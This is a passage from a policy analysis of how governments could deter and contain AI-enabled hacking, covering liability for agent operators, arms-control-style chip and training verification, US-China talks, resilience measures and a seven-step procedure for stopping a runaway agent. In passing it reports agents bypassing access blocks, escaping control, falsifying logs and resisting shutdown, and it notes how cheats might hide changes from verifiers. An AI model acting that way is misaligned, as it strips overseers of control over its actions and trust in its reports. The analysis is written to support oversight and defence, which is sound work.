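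Repeat offenders face more risk, but they also earn more. If the chance of getting caught is 1% per campaign, the chance of getting caught at least once in 50 campaigns is about 40%. A successful operator would have made $9.75 million from those 50 campaigns, so reducing the profit also helps. If victims refuse more often and the expected income drops to $20,000 per campaign, the penalty needed to deter an operator with a 30% chance of getting caught falls to $50,000.

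The threat of prison does not deter attackers who expect to die. But the people who supply them with money, equipment or accounts usually expect to live, so it may still deter those suppliers.

The reasoning also fails when a government refuses to extradite a criminal, because no sentence is long enough to deter someone whose chance of punishment is close to zero. An indictment still limits where the person can travel, as Vasinskyi's arrest at the Polish border showed, but a hacker content to stay in Russia loses little. Other governments then have to put pressure on the protecting state, for instance through sanctions.

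### Crimes that the user did not order

An agent can't go to prison, so prosecutors have to find a person who is at fault. The easiest case is a user who orders a kind of attack and lets the agent choose the victims. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, the intent to gain unauthorized access need not be directed at any particular computer. A hacker who tells agents to break into online shops would therefore be guilty even without knowing which shops they chose.

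The Morris worm did far more damage than its creator, Robert Morris, wanted. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove that he intended to access computers without permission, but not that he intended the damage. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. By the same reasoning, an extortionist whose AI agent unexpectedly disables a hospital can't escape conviction by saying that the agent was only supposed to copy files.

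US law now adjusts the sentence for damaging a computer to the offender's state of mind. For a first offence, somebody who causes the damage intentionally can face up to ten years in prison. Somebody who breaks in intentionally can face up to five years if they cause damage recklessly, and up to one year if they cause it without being reckless. Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious and unjustified risk and taking it anyway.

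These rules leave a gap when nobody intended the break-in. Suppose a user asks an agent to collect health statistics, and the agent gets around a block and opens private files. Australia's prime minister has said that an OpenAI agent did much the same in June, when it entered a Medicare statistics portal. Even the two lesser American offences require the user to have intended unauthorized access. The treaties don't require countries to punish unintentional acts either, and Azerbaijan has gone further, reserving the right to punish access only where the offender breached security measures with dishonest intent.

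A legislature could fill the gap by making it a crime to operate an agent recklessly. The prosecution would have to prove that the user knew the agent might break into other systems and ran it without reasonable precautions. Earlier warnings would be strong evidence of that knowledge. A company whose agent has already escaped once would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a second escape, and prosecutors can use its alerts and messages to show what the staff knew.

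A duty to supervise would go further, because the prosecution would not have to prove that the user knew about the danger. American food and drug law already imposes such a duty. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a warehouse. He shared responsibility for the company's operations, and the law required him to look for violations and correct them.

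The Budapest Convention also makes companies liable when poor supervision lets someone commit a crime for their benefit, but the offender has to be a natural person acting under the company's authority, which excludes AI agents. Legislators could extend this duty of supervision to organizations that run agents able to hack. These organizations would have to limit what each agent can reach, keep its logs, have somebody watch the alerts, and be able to stop the agent.

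It would be unfair to give everybody the same duty to supervise an AI agent. A person who asks a commercial agent to book a holiday has no practical way to supervise its network traffic, but the provider does. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and connects it to hacking tools has chosen the risk and taken over the provider's job of controlling it. That person should have the full duty to supervise, even if nobody meant to attack the agent's first victim.

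## Getting states to comply

In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. None has stood trial, because Russia employs them and would have to hand them over. When a government evades the rules, other governments can only make compliance more attractive or evasion harder. The tools they need depend on which of three problems they face.

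| Problem | Example | Tools to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival power refuses limits | The United States and China, each racing to stay ahead | An agreement with inspection; until then, denial of supplies and threats | Each side fears that the other will use the time to get ahead |
| A state signs and cheats | The Soviet Union and biological weapons | Inspection, spying, and penalties that members agree in advance | The cheat can hide what nobody counts, or leave |
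| A state shelters or employs criminals | Russia and its ransomware gangs; North Korea and its thieves | Sanctions, frozen money, bargains over particular suspects | A heavily sanctioned state has little left to lose |

### What nuclear inspectors measure

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 left five states with nuclear weapons and required every other member to accept inspection of its nuclear material. In return, members could get help with nuclear power.

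The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, largely by bookkeeping. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg, it should have 530 kg left. If inspectors find 521 kg, 9 kg is missing, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb. But a 1% error in measuring 530 kg is 5.3 kg, so the shortfall might come from measurement error. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, put seals on containers and wipe surfaces for traces of material.

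Nuclear bookkeeping covers only what a state declares. Iraq passed its inspections in the 1980s while running a secret nuclear weapons programme, some of it at a site the inspectors visited. After the programme was discovered in 1991, the IAEA drew up an extra agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take more samples, but states can decline to sign it.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. The IAEA's chemists concluded from samples that it had separated plutonium several times and probably had more than it declared. When the agency asked to see two undeclared sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave the three months' notice the treaty requires for withdrawal. It suspended its withdrawal a day before the notice ran out.

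In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, saying it had already served the rest of its notice period in 1993. It tested a bomb in 2006.

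The inspectors caught the false declaration within about a year, but the other members had no good response to it. They had also let a state acquire nuclear skills as a member and then leave with those skills. An AI treaty should therefore specify in advance what a departing member has to give back, such as the chips it was able to buy because it was a member.

### Chemical and biological weapons

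The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its members. Members declare their stocks and the factories that handle certain chemicals. They destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared agents while inspectors watched, finishing in 2023. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants.

Any member of the treaty can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours. The host may cover documents and equipment unrelated to the complaint, but must show in some other way that they don't violate the treaty. AI companies would want the same right to cover their models' weights, since an inspector who could read the weights could steal them.

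No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection. If inspectors found nothing, the accuser would be embarrassed and might face a demand to inspect its own sites. Syria shows the risk of relying on declarations instead. It joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but international investigators concluded that its forces used sarin in 2017.

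The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government helped write the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian drug organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the programme's size only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

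Satellites could photograph the buildings of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, but could not show whether its fermenters were growing vaccines or weapons. Data centres pose a similar problem, because the same chips can run a bank's chatbot or train a hacking model. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections to the treaty, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss the cheats and expose honest companies' secrets. AI companies will probably make both arguments.

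### What inspectors could count for AI

| What to count | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The most computing a state could do | Smuggled chips and undeclared factories |
| Electricity and heat | Where the large sites are | Small sites, and sites beside other heavy users |
| Data centres | Which chips are linked together | What the chips are computing |
| Training runs | Whether a project stayed within its limit | Runs on chips that nobody declared |
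| Reports from staff | Secret projects and false records | Projects whose staff are loyal or frightened |

Chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium in AI, and their supply is even easier to monitor. Each item on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

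A treaty would need a threshold for undeclared chips, like the 8 kg threshold for plutonium in nuclear safeguards. At 40% of top speed, 100,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A country that declared a million of these chips and hid another 10,000, or 1% more, could complete the same run on the hidden chips in nine or ten months. To prevent this, inspectors would have to count chips to within 1%, and more precisely each year as training becomes more efficient.

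### Which checks researchers have tried

In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent approaches that could check what declared chips are doing without revealing a company's secrets. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The researchers warned that some of the technology did not exist yet or had not faced serious attempts to defeat it.

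Belfield describes a proposal for auditors to send puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to solve its puzzle in time may be in use for a training run that nobody reported. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the owner's data stays private. But the chip may instead be serving ordinary customers, so a failed puzzle is only a reason to ask questions.

Repeating part of the training would give stronger evidence. The developer saves the model's weights at regular points during training and hands over the data used in between. The inspector picks a few stretches, trains the model again from one saved point to the next, and checks that the results match. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud tried a version of this on small language models in 2023. Large models take much more computing to check. Repeating 1% of a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 1,000 H100s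 about 29 days, in a data centre that both governments trusted.

The results won't match exactly because different chips round numbers slightly differently, so a cheat could try to hide a change among the rounding errors. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues reported progress on this problem for models that are answering questions rather than being trained. By recomputing a few hundred words of output, they could tell whether a provider had secretly swapped in a cruder version of the model.

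| Method | Trials on real equipment |
|---|---|
| Locating chips by signal delay | In commercial use, on chips whose owners mostly have no reason to cheat |
| Recomputing a model's answers | Tested on open models running on ordinary AI chips |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Tested on small models |
| Monitoring devices attached to chips | Mostly designs and early prototypes |
| Reports from insiders | Long used in arms control, hardly at all for AI treaties |

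No two rival governments are known to have tried any of these methods in each other's data centres. Two friendly countries could run a first trial without waiting for a treaty. They could let each other's inspectors examine one data centre while a separate team tried to deceive them, then publish how often the deception worked.

### An agency and a chip treaty

In his 2021 book *We, the Robots?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would offer countries a bargain modelled on the IAEA's. They would get help with beneficial uses of AI in return for promising not to turn it into a weapon. He defined weapons narrowly as lethal systems that lack meaningful human control, and more broadly as any AI that poses a real risk of becoming uncontrollable.

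Belfield proposes an agency that would both spread the benefits of AI and monitor safeguards. It would grow out of the network of government AI testing institutes. National regulators would handle most of the regulation, first requiring notice of large training runs, then risk assessments and perhaps advance approval, which governments already require for rocket launches. The agency would make national rules consistent and check that governments apply them, first by reviewing documents and later by inspecting data centres.

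A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would pressure countries to comply by barring those without a certified system of regulation from importing advanced chips. Auditors would spot-check chips against an international register, and security features inside the chips would come later.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in 2023 that a global regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work. He thought many nations would never give up algorithmic capabilities while their adversaries were building them. He preferred constant communication among governments, developers and professional bodies, with agreements on particular malicious uses. He also wanted the United States to keep up with whatever its adversaries built.

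Belfield's design partly answers this objection. The agency would inspect governments instead of regulating companies directly, and a country that stayed out would lose its chip supply, so keeping the promise would not depend on goodwill. The threat of losing chips would work on the many countries that import all their advanced chips. It would work less well on China, which makes some of its own and can already smuggle or rent others. For the two leading powers, Thierer's objection stands unless both want limits for their own reasons.

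Belfield also says his scenarios would be much less attractive if developers found far more efficient methods or learned to spread training across many sites. Efficiency has been improving fast enough to make this a serious weakness in his scenarios, at least for large models.

The politics are difficult too. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. His administration might accept inspection of China's data centres, but China would expect to inspect American ones in return.

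### A verified halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned for years that superhuman AI could kill everyone, think an agency supervising the race would not be enough. In November 2025 they published a draft agreement to stop the race. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor smaller ones down to 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI systems.

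The limit of 16 chips follows from the training limit, though it looks very strict given that 16 chips would cost about $500,000. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of top speed would need about five years to do 10²⁴ operations. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in a little over two months. So the halt also has to stop research that makes training more efficient.

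That ban is the hardest part to verify, because chips have serial numbers but a better algorithm can be a page of mathematics in somebody's notebook. The biological weapons treaty has the same difficulty. MIRI's researchers would rely on legal prohibitions and several kinds of checks, including protection for insiders who report violations. Pasechnik's case partly supports their approach, since he exposed the Soviet programme, but he did so 14 years after the biological weapons treaty came into force.

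Critics also point out that a halt would delay medicines and other benefits, and that neither China nor the United States would agree to it. MIRI's researchers admit that the political will does not exist. Their draft is a plan for governments to use if a disaster or a frightening discovery changes their minds, which seems reasonable to prepare. It is much less useful to a regulator who needs something both countries might sign next year.

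### Threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to deter each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that if one state tried to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project rather than be dominated. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A rival could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and bomb the buildings as a last resort. Because each state would expect sabotage, none would make the attempt.

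The three believe this already describes the situation, because data centres are large and hard to defend. They want governments to make the threat safer by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities and allowing some inspection. They most want to deter projects in which AI systems improve AI with little human involvement.

Nuclear deterrence depends on events that everybody can see, such as a missile launch. Critics reply that a state can't easily tell whether a rival's data centre is running a dangerous project or serving customers, so the state might attack a harmless project or miss the dangerous one. Sabotage may also cause little delay if the developer has copies of the model's weights elsewhere.

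Past attacks on nuclear programmes partly support the critics. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then put far more people and money into the secret programme that inspectors found ten years later. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them. The worm also spread beyond the plant and infected roughly 100,000 computers worldwide.

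In 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics that deterrence does not need perfect information and that the alternatives are worse. They are right that no agreement removes the option of sabotage, so governments should consider it. Sabotage is still a very crude way to control evaders, because it could stop a state from building one enormous data centre, but nobody would bomb a country for running a few hundred chips.

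### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two delegations (UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). The two countries' presidents then met in Washington, where they formally established the dialogue and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House promised another exchange by November and Beijing promised one in November.

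Neither statement defines an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Stephen Wu, who founded an investment fund, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash, and who will be at each end of the line. It also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who warned that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that it was not a deliberate attack.

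Officials using the channel can only pass on what their government knows. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until a week after the break-in ended. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, an American official could have spent that week denying any involvement in good faith. The channel therefore needs national rules that make developers report lost agents quickly, and a promise from each side to investigate when the other calls.

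玉渊谭天, an account tied to China's state broadcaster, proposed in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that China and the United States first agree on which model behaviour counts as serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how soon, what to share, and what happens to a government that does not report. The account also mentions a California state senator who thinks his state could start cooperating before Washington does.

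On 10 November Bessent said he expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would help a regulator even without a treaty, because two governments that measure a danger the same way can at least tell whether they disagree.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account of the meeting mentions only keeping AI under human control and names no limits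 on military systems. Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise about nuclear weapons in 2024.

It is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Checking would be very hard because the same drone can either wait for a person's approval or strike without it, depending on its software.

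The exchange promised for November was separate from the presidents' meeting. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, five days after the presidents met, described the exchange as still due that month. Whether the delegations met on the 27th is unconfirmed. Abiri wants the talks to turn to what developers must do before they release a system, which would lead the two countries to discuss approval.

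Chip controls make it harder to get states to comply. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the American rule of 16 November on rented computing, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He thinks Trump finds it easier to allow talks because he is confident that America is ahead. If Chan is right, a Chinese breakthrough could end the talks.

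### How fear of losing control could support a deal

Governments usually sign arms agreements because they fear each other. With AI they may also fear their own systems, which could change their incentives to agree. As an example with invented values, suppose that for one of two rival powers, staying level is worth 0, winning the race is worth 100, and losing it is worth −300. A system that nobody can control is a catastrophe worth −1,000 to both powers. Each power that races has the same independent chance of causing this catastrophe. If both race and neither causes it, they stay level.

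| What the two powers do | Value if each racer's risk is 2% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 78 | −10 | −120 |
| It holds back and its rival races | −314 | −370 | −440 |
| Both race | −40 | −190 | −360 |

The more two rival powers fear losing control of AI, the less inspection an agreement between them needs. If they put the risk at 2%, racing is better for each whatever the other does, so neither would keep an agreement that it could safely break. At 10%, each would hold back only if it were about 95% confident that the other was doing the same, which is a lot to ask of inspectors. At 20%, each would need to be only 40% confident.

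The numbers are made up, but they show what each government would have to believe. Xi and Bessent have both said that people must stay in control of AI. But their governments continue to compete, which fits a low estimate of the danger better than a high one. Evidence could change that. If American and Chinese laboratories each found that their own models resisted shutdown, and could repeat each other's tests, the two governments would have a reason to hold back that did not depend on trusting each other.

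### Sanctioned and sheltering states

North Korea would have reason to accept a higher risk of the same danger. In the example, a power that could gain 100 by racing against a rival that held back would accept a risk of up to about 9%. A government that expected to gain 300, because AI would bring in money that sanctions deny it, would accept about 23%. North Korea may also care less about the harm, because a hacking agent that spread out of control across the internet would do most of its damage in richer countries with more computers, and North Korea has few outside internet connections.

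More sanctions would add little to those North Korea already faces, and the evidence on sanctions in general is discouraging. A well-known study of 115 cases counted 40 successes, but the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed those 40 in 1997 and accepted only five. In many of the others, military force had settled the dispute or the target had conceded nothing. UN sanctions also depend on the permanent members of the Security Council. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

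Sanctions are better at raising an evader's costs than at changing its policy. Freezing stolen cryptocurrency and stopping chip shipments reduce what North Korea can build even if its policy never changes. Other states can offer to lift some sanctions in return for inspection, as they did with Iran in 2015. That gives a sanctioned government something to lose, but it works only if the government believes the relief will last, and the United States left the Iran deal in 2018.

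States that shelter criminals sometimes give them up to get something else they want. After President Biden pressed President Putin about ransomware, Russia's security service detained 14 alleged members of the REvil gang in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation soon ended. Chinese President Xi Jinping, speaking in Shenzhen, praised joint work with the United States against online fraud, so China can also help when it chooses.

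States are less willing to restrain hackers they employ. In 2015, after the United States prepared sanctions over the theft of trade secrets, Presidents Xi and Obama promised that neither government would support such theft for commercial gain. The security company FireEye found that intrusions by Chinese groups had dropped sharply, though the drop began a year before the promise. By late 2018 a senior American intelligence official was accusing China of breaking the promise.

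That promise had no inspectors, and a promise to control AI agents would be similarly hard to verify if it covered only intentions. Governments could instead name acts that victims can observe, such as an agent entering a hospital's network, and agree that the country the agent came from must help stop it within a fixed number of hours. The victim would not have to prove who gave the order. A government that repeatedly failed to help would lose a specific benefit, such as licences to import chips, which would matter to a state that still trades with the world.

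## Limiting harm and testing the whole regime

Some governments will keep employing hackers whatever they promise, and some criminals will run models that no provider can switch off. A designer therefore has to assume that some attacks will get through, and reduce the damage they do. Resilience is society's ability to prevent, absorb and repair harm from misuse that nobody stopped at its source.

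Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, compare this with climate policy, where governments try to cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. They describe harm from AI as a chain. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Rules for developers act on the first two links. Three kinds of measures act on the rest:

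- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, for example through a credible threat of prosecution.
- Defence makes the use less likely to succeed. A hospital that has repaired its software is harder to break into.
- Remedy limits what follows a success, as when the hospital has backup power and can restore its records.

Several modest measures can together prevent most of the harm. If avoidance stopped half of all attacks, defence stopped half of the remainder and remedy halved the damage from each successful attack, an eighth of the harm would be left. The scheme doesn't show which measures are worth funding, and Bernardi and colleagues say they make no claims about the merits of their examples.

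### Resilience or restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put resilience first. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they reject "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many people can get powerful AI, such as developer licences, chip export controls and bans on open weights. They expect enforcement to become harsher as training gets cheaper and governments have to watch more people.

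They also think restriction is brittle. If a country relies on a few companies to prevent access to dangerous models, one leak or one cheaper training method can defeat the policy, and the country may have neglected its other defences in the meantime.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and that anybody can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. The paper concedes that the internet's early years were rough, with teenagers taking down leading shopping sites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended now.

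This history is reassuring about big software companies, which can repair the flaws they find, but less so about hospitals. Also, the older tools only found flaws, whereas an AI agent can find one, exploit it and steal the data without a skilled person.

Kapoor and Narayanan say governments neglect resilience because it requires many agencies and companies to cooperate, while restricting a model takes one order to one company. They admit that the US federal government is not known for being good at organizing such cooperation, which is a serious weakness in a plan that depends on it.

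Part of their case also depends on what kind of technology AI turns out to be. They think that early warning systems and whistleblower protection would help in any future, but that releasing open models for defence could make a superintelligent system harder to control. One critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, rejects their view of AI but thinks their policy conclusions may be right, because the West can't safely slow its defences while adversaries speed up their attacks.

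For hacking, a government doesn't have to choose, because restrictions give defenders time to make repairs.

### Biological attacks and DNA orders

Biology is harder because defence can be much slower than attack. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine that December, which was unusually fast. An international coalition now aims to cut that time to 100 days. But if infections doubled every five days, one case would still become about a million in 100 days. Masks and ventilation can help before there is a vaccine, but only if officials notice the outbreak early.

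Kapoor and Narayanan were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who cites biological and cyber risks as reasons for extraordinary government action. They reply that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make those harder to get without controlling AI. This is a good reply, but it is also an argument for restricting access. Checking DNA orders burdens far fewer people than AI licensing, but it has the same brittleness they dislike in licensing, since a single careless supplier may be enough to defeat it.

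Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that do this, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the policy. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025.

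Tests have found gaps in these checks. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, sent disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI design tools could alter dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

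Suppliers also need to warn each other. If each of 38 suppliers independently caught 90% of dangerous orders, a customer who tried them all would have about a 98% chance of getting an order past at least one. If the first refusal alerted every other supplier, the chance would fall to about 10%. A mandatory scheme should therefore require suppliers to report refusals, and it should cover private buyers as well as those with public grants.

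### Repairing software faster

Verizon's 2024 study of data breaches found that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, counting from the day a fix was available. Google's Mandiant unit found that attackers in 2023 took five days on average to start exploiting a newly disclosed flaw. Both figures predate AI agents that turn a published fix into an attack.

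Khaama Press reports that John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says attackers are mostly exploiting known kinds of weaknesses faster and on a larger scale, and that defenders will also have to use agents. Google sells such agents, but US government advice also points to known weaknesses. The National Security Agency (NSA) lists unpatched systems, badly configured networks and weak logins among the main openings for attackers who use AI, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) cites experts who think established security methods can largely control the danger. They may be right about the methods, but many organizations were slow to apply them even before AI made attacks faster.

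Automated repair of software flaws has had some success. Bernardi and colleagues cite a US government contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, as an example of adapting before harm occurs. In its final round in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organizers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, though the systems also found 18 natural flaws.

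Legal deadlines for repairing security flaws are uneven. CISA's three-day limit for the highest-risk flaws binds only federal agencies, and most American companies have no general deadline. The EU's NIS2 directive requires hospitals, energy companies and other important organizations to manage vulnerabilities, but sets no fixed number of days for each repair.

### Early access for defenders

If defenders get a strong model before attackers do, they can look for flaws first. Developers currently decide for themselves who gets early access, through programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Kapoor and Narayanan consider these programmes important but insufficient, because the organizations with the weakest defences often have nobody to use the model.

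This autumn security researchers disclosed two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. *The Intruder That Answers To No One* (andmagazine) reports that OpenAI credited the security firm Calif with finding one of them using an OpenAI model, and that another firm, Wiz, found both independently. US agencies told organizations to install the patch immediately or disconnect. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline after the disclosure. It was much better for researchers to find the flaws before criminals did, but many website owners then had to act at once.

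A model can also find flaws faster than people can repair them. If defenders found 1,000 a month and software maintainers could repair 300, the backlog after six months would be 4,200 known flaws, and a list of them would be very useful to thieves. Public money for early access should therefore also pay for maintainers. It would help most at companies whose software is used by thousands of small organizations, because the maker of a hospital records program, for example, can repair a flaw once for all its customers.

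### Limits on what agents can buy or control

A bank can refuse an AI agent's payment, and a power station can refuse its command, without knowing which model runs the agent. An evader who removes every limit inside the agent still can't remove the limits at the bank or power station.

The best evidence comes from payments. European law requires customers to confirm most electronic payments with a second proof of identity. In 2024 the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported that card fraud was about ten times as common when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the rule may not apply. Other differences between countries may explain part of the gap. A similar rule could require a person to confirm an agent's first payment to a new supplier, or any purchase above a set amount.

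Organizations can also limit the agents they run themselves. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends giving each agent its own short-lived credentials that the owner can cancel, and keeping activity logs where the agent can't alter them. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organization orders its agents to stop and checks that they have lost access. The drill has to include teams of agents, since tests of single agents can miss what a group can do.

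The biggest gap is in identifying the customers of cloud companies. Anti-money-laundering laws require banks to identify their customers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a similar duty for American cloud companies with foreign customers, but it had not completed the rule by the end of 2025.

### Recovery plans

After the NotPetya malware hit Maersk, the shipping company rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. It nearly couldn't, because the malware had wiped almost every copy of the records that controlled access to its network. One copy survived because a power cut had disconnected Maersk's office in Ghana. Under a recovery plan, a company deliberately keeps a copy offline so that it doesn't have to rely on such luck.

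In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, ransomware victims whose backups were damaged in the attack reported median recovery costs of $3 million, compared with $375,000 for other victims. Organizations that lose their backups probably have weaker security overall, so good backups may account for only part of the difference.

NIS2 requires the organizations it covers to plan for backups and disaster recovery. American health-care providers have a similar duty under the federal health privacy law. But a hospital can comply on paper without ever having tried to restore its backup, so inspectors should ask it to rebuild one system from its backup while they watch.

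Recovery plans are also useful when nobody has attacked. In November 2026 technical failures halted US air travel and interrupted some banking services. The Department of Homeland Security blamed ageing computers, not hackers, but passengers still needed a working backup.

### Stopping a runaway system without its operator's help

Limits and backups reduce the damage from an attack that ends on its own. But a runaway agent may continue until somebody stops it, and an unknown or hostile operator won't help.

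In October 2026, three US agencies (CISA, the NSA and NIST) recommended ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test advanced agents, in a document called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for advanced AI.) The guidance defines a control incident as significant "uninstructed" action that breaks the operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that this leaves out actions an attacker has induced. A criminal's agent that spreads because its owner told it to would therefore fall outside the definition, even if the owner could no longer call it back.

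A procedure for that case could have seven steps.

| Step | Who can act in the United States | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and confirm | Owners of the attacked systems, security companies and cloud companies, with CISA collecting reports | The agent falsifies its logs, or victims stay silent |
| 2. Share signatures | CISA, industry groups and foreign counterparts | The agent changes its methods |
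| 3. Cut hosting | The cloud company under its contract, or police with a court order | Copies run abroad or on hacked computers |
| 4. Cancel credentials | Account owners, and the companies that issue logins and model access | The agent has credentials that nobody knows about |
| 5. Freeze payments | Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, or a court | The money is in a private wallet |
| 6. Remove copies and restore | System owners, or the FBI with a warrant | A dormant copy survives |
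| 7. Investigate | Police and prosecutors, with outside technical experts | Someone has deleted the evidence |

Detection has been slow even when the operator was willing to help. TechRadar's contributor reports that one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip that went unnoticed for 72 days, that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach involving its Gemini model. Victims therefore need a public contact point that doesn't depend on the developer noticing first.

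A signature is anything that helps others recognize an attack, such as a network address or a file's fingerprint. An agent can rewrite its code between victims, so responders should also share what it needs to operate, including its payment addresses and the models it calls.

Responders should carry out steps 3 to 5 together where they can, because an agent that loses its host but keeps its money and passwords can rent another host. Before the shutdown, the host should copy the agent's weights, instructions and logs, unless waiting would endanger people.

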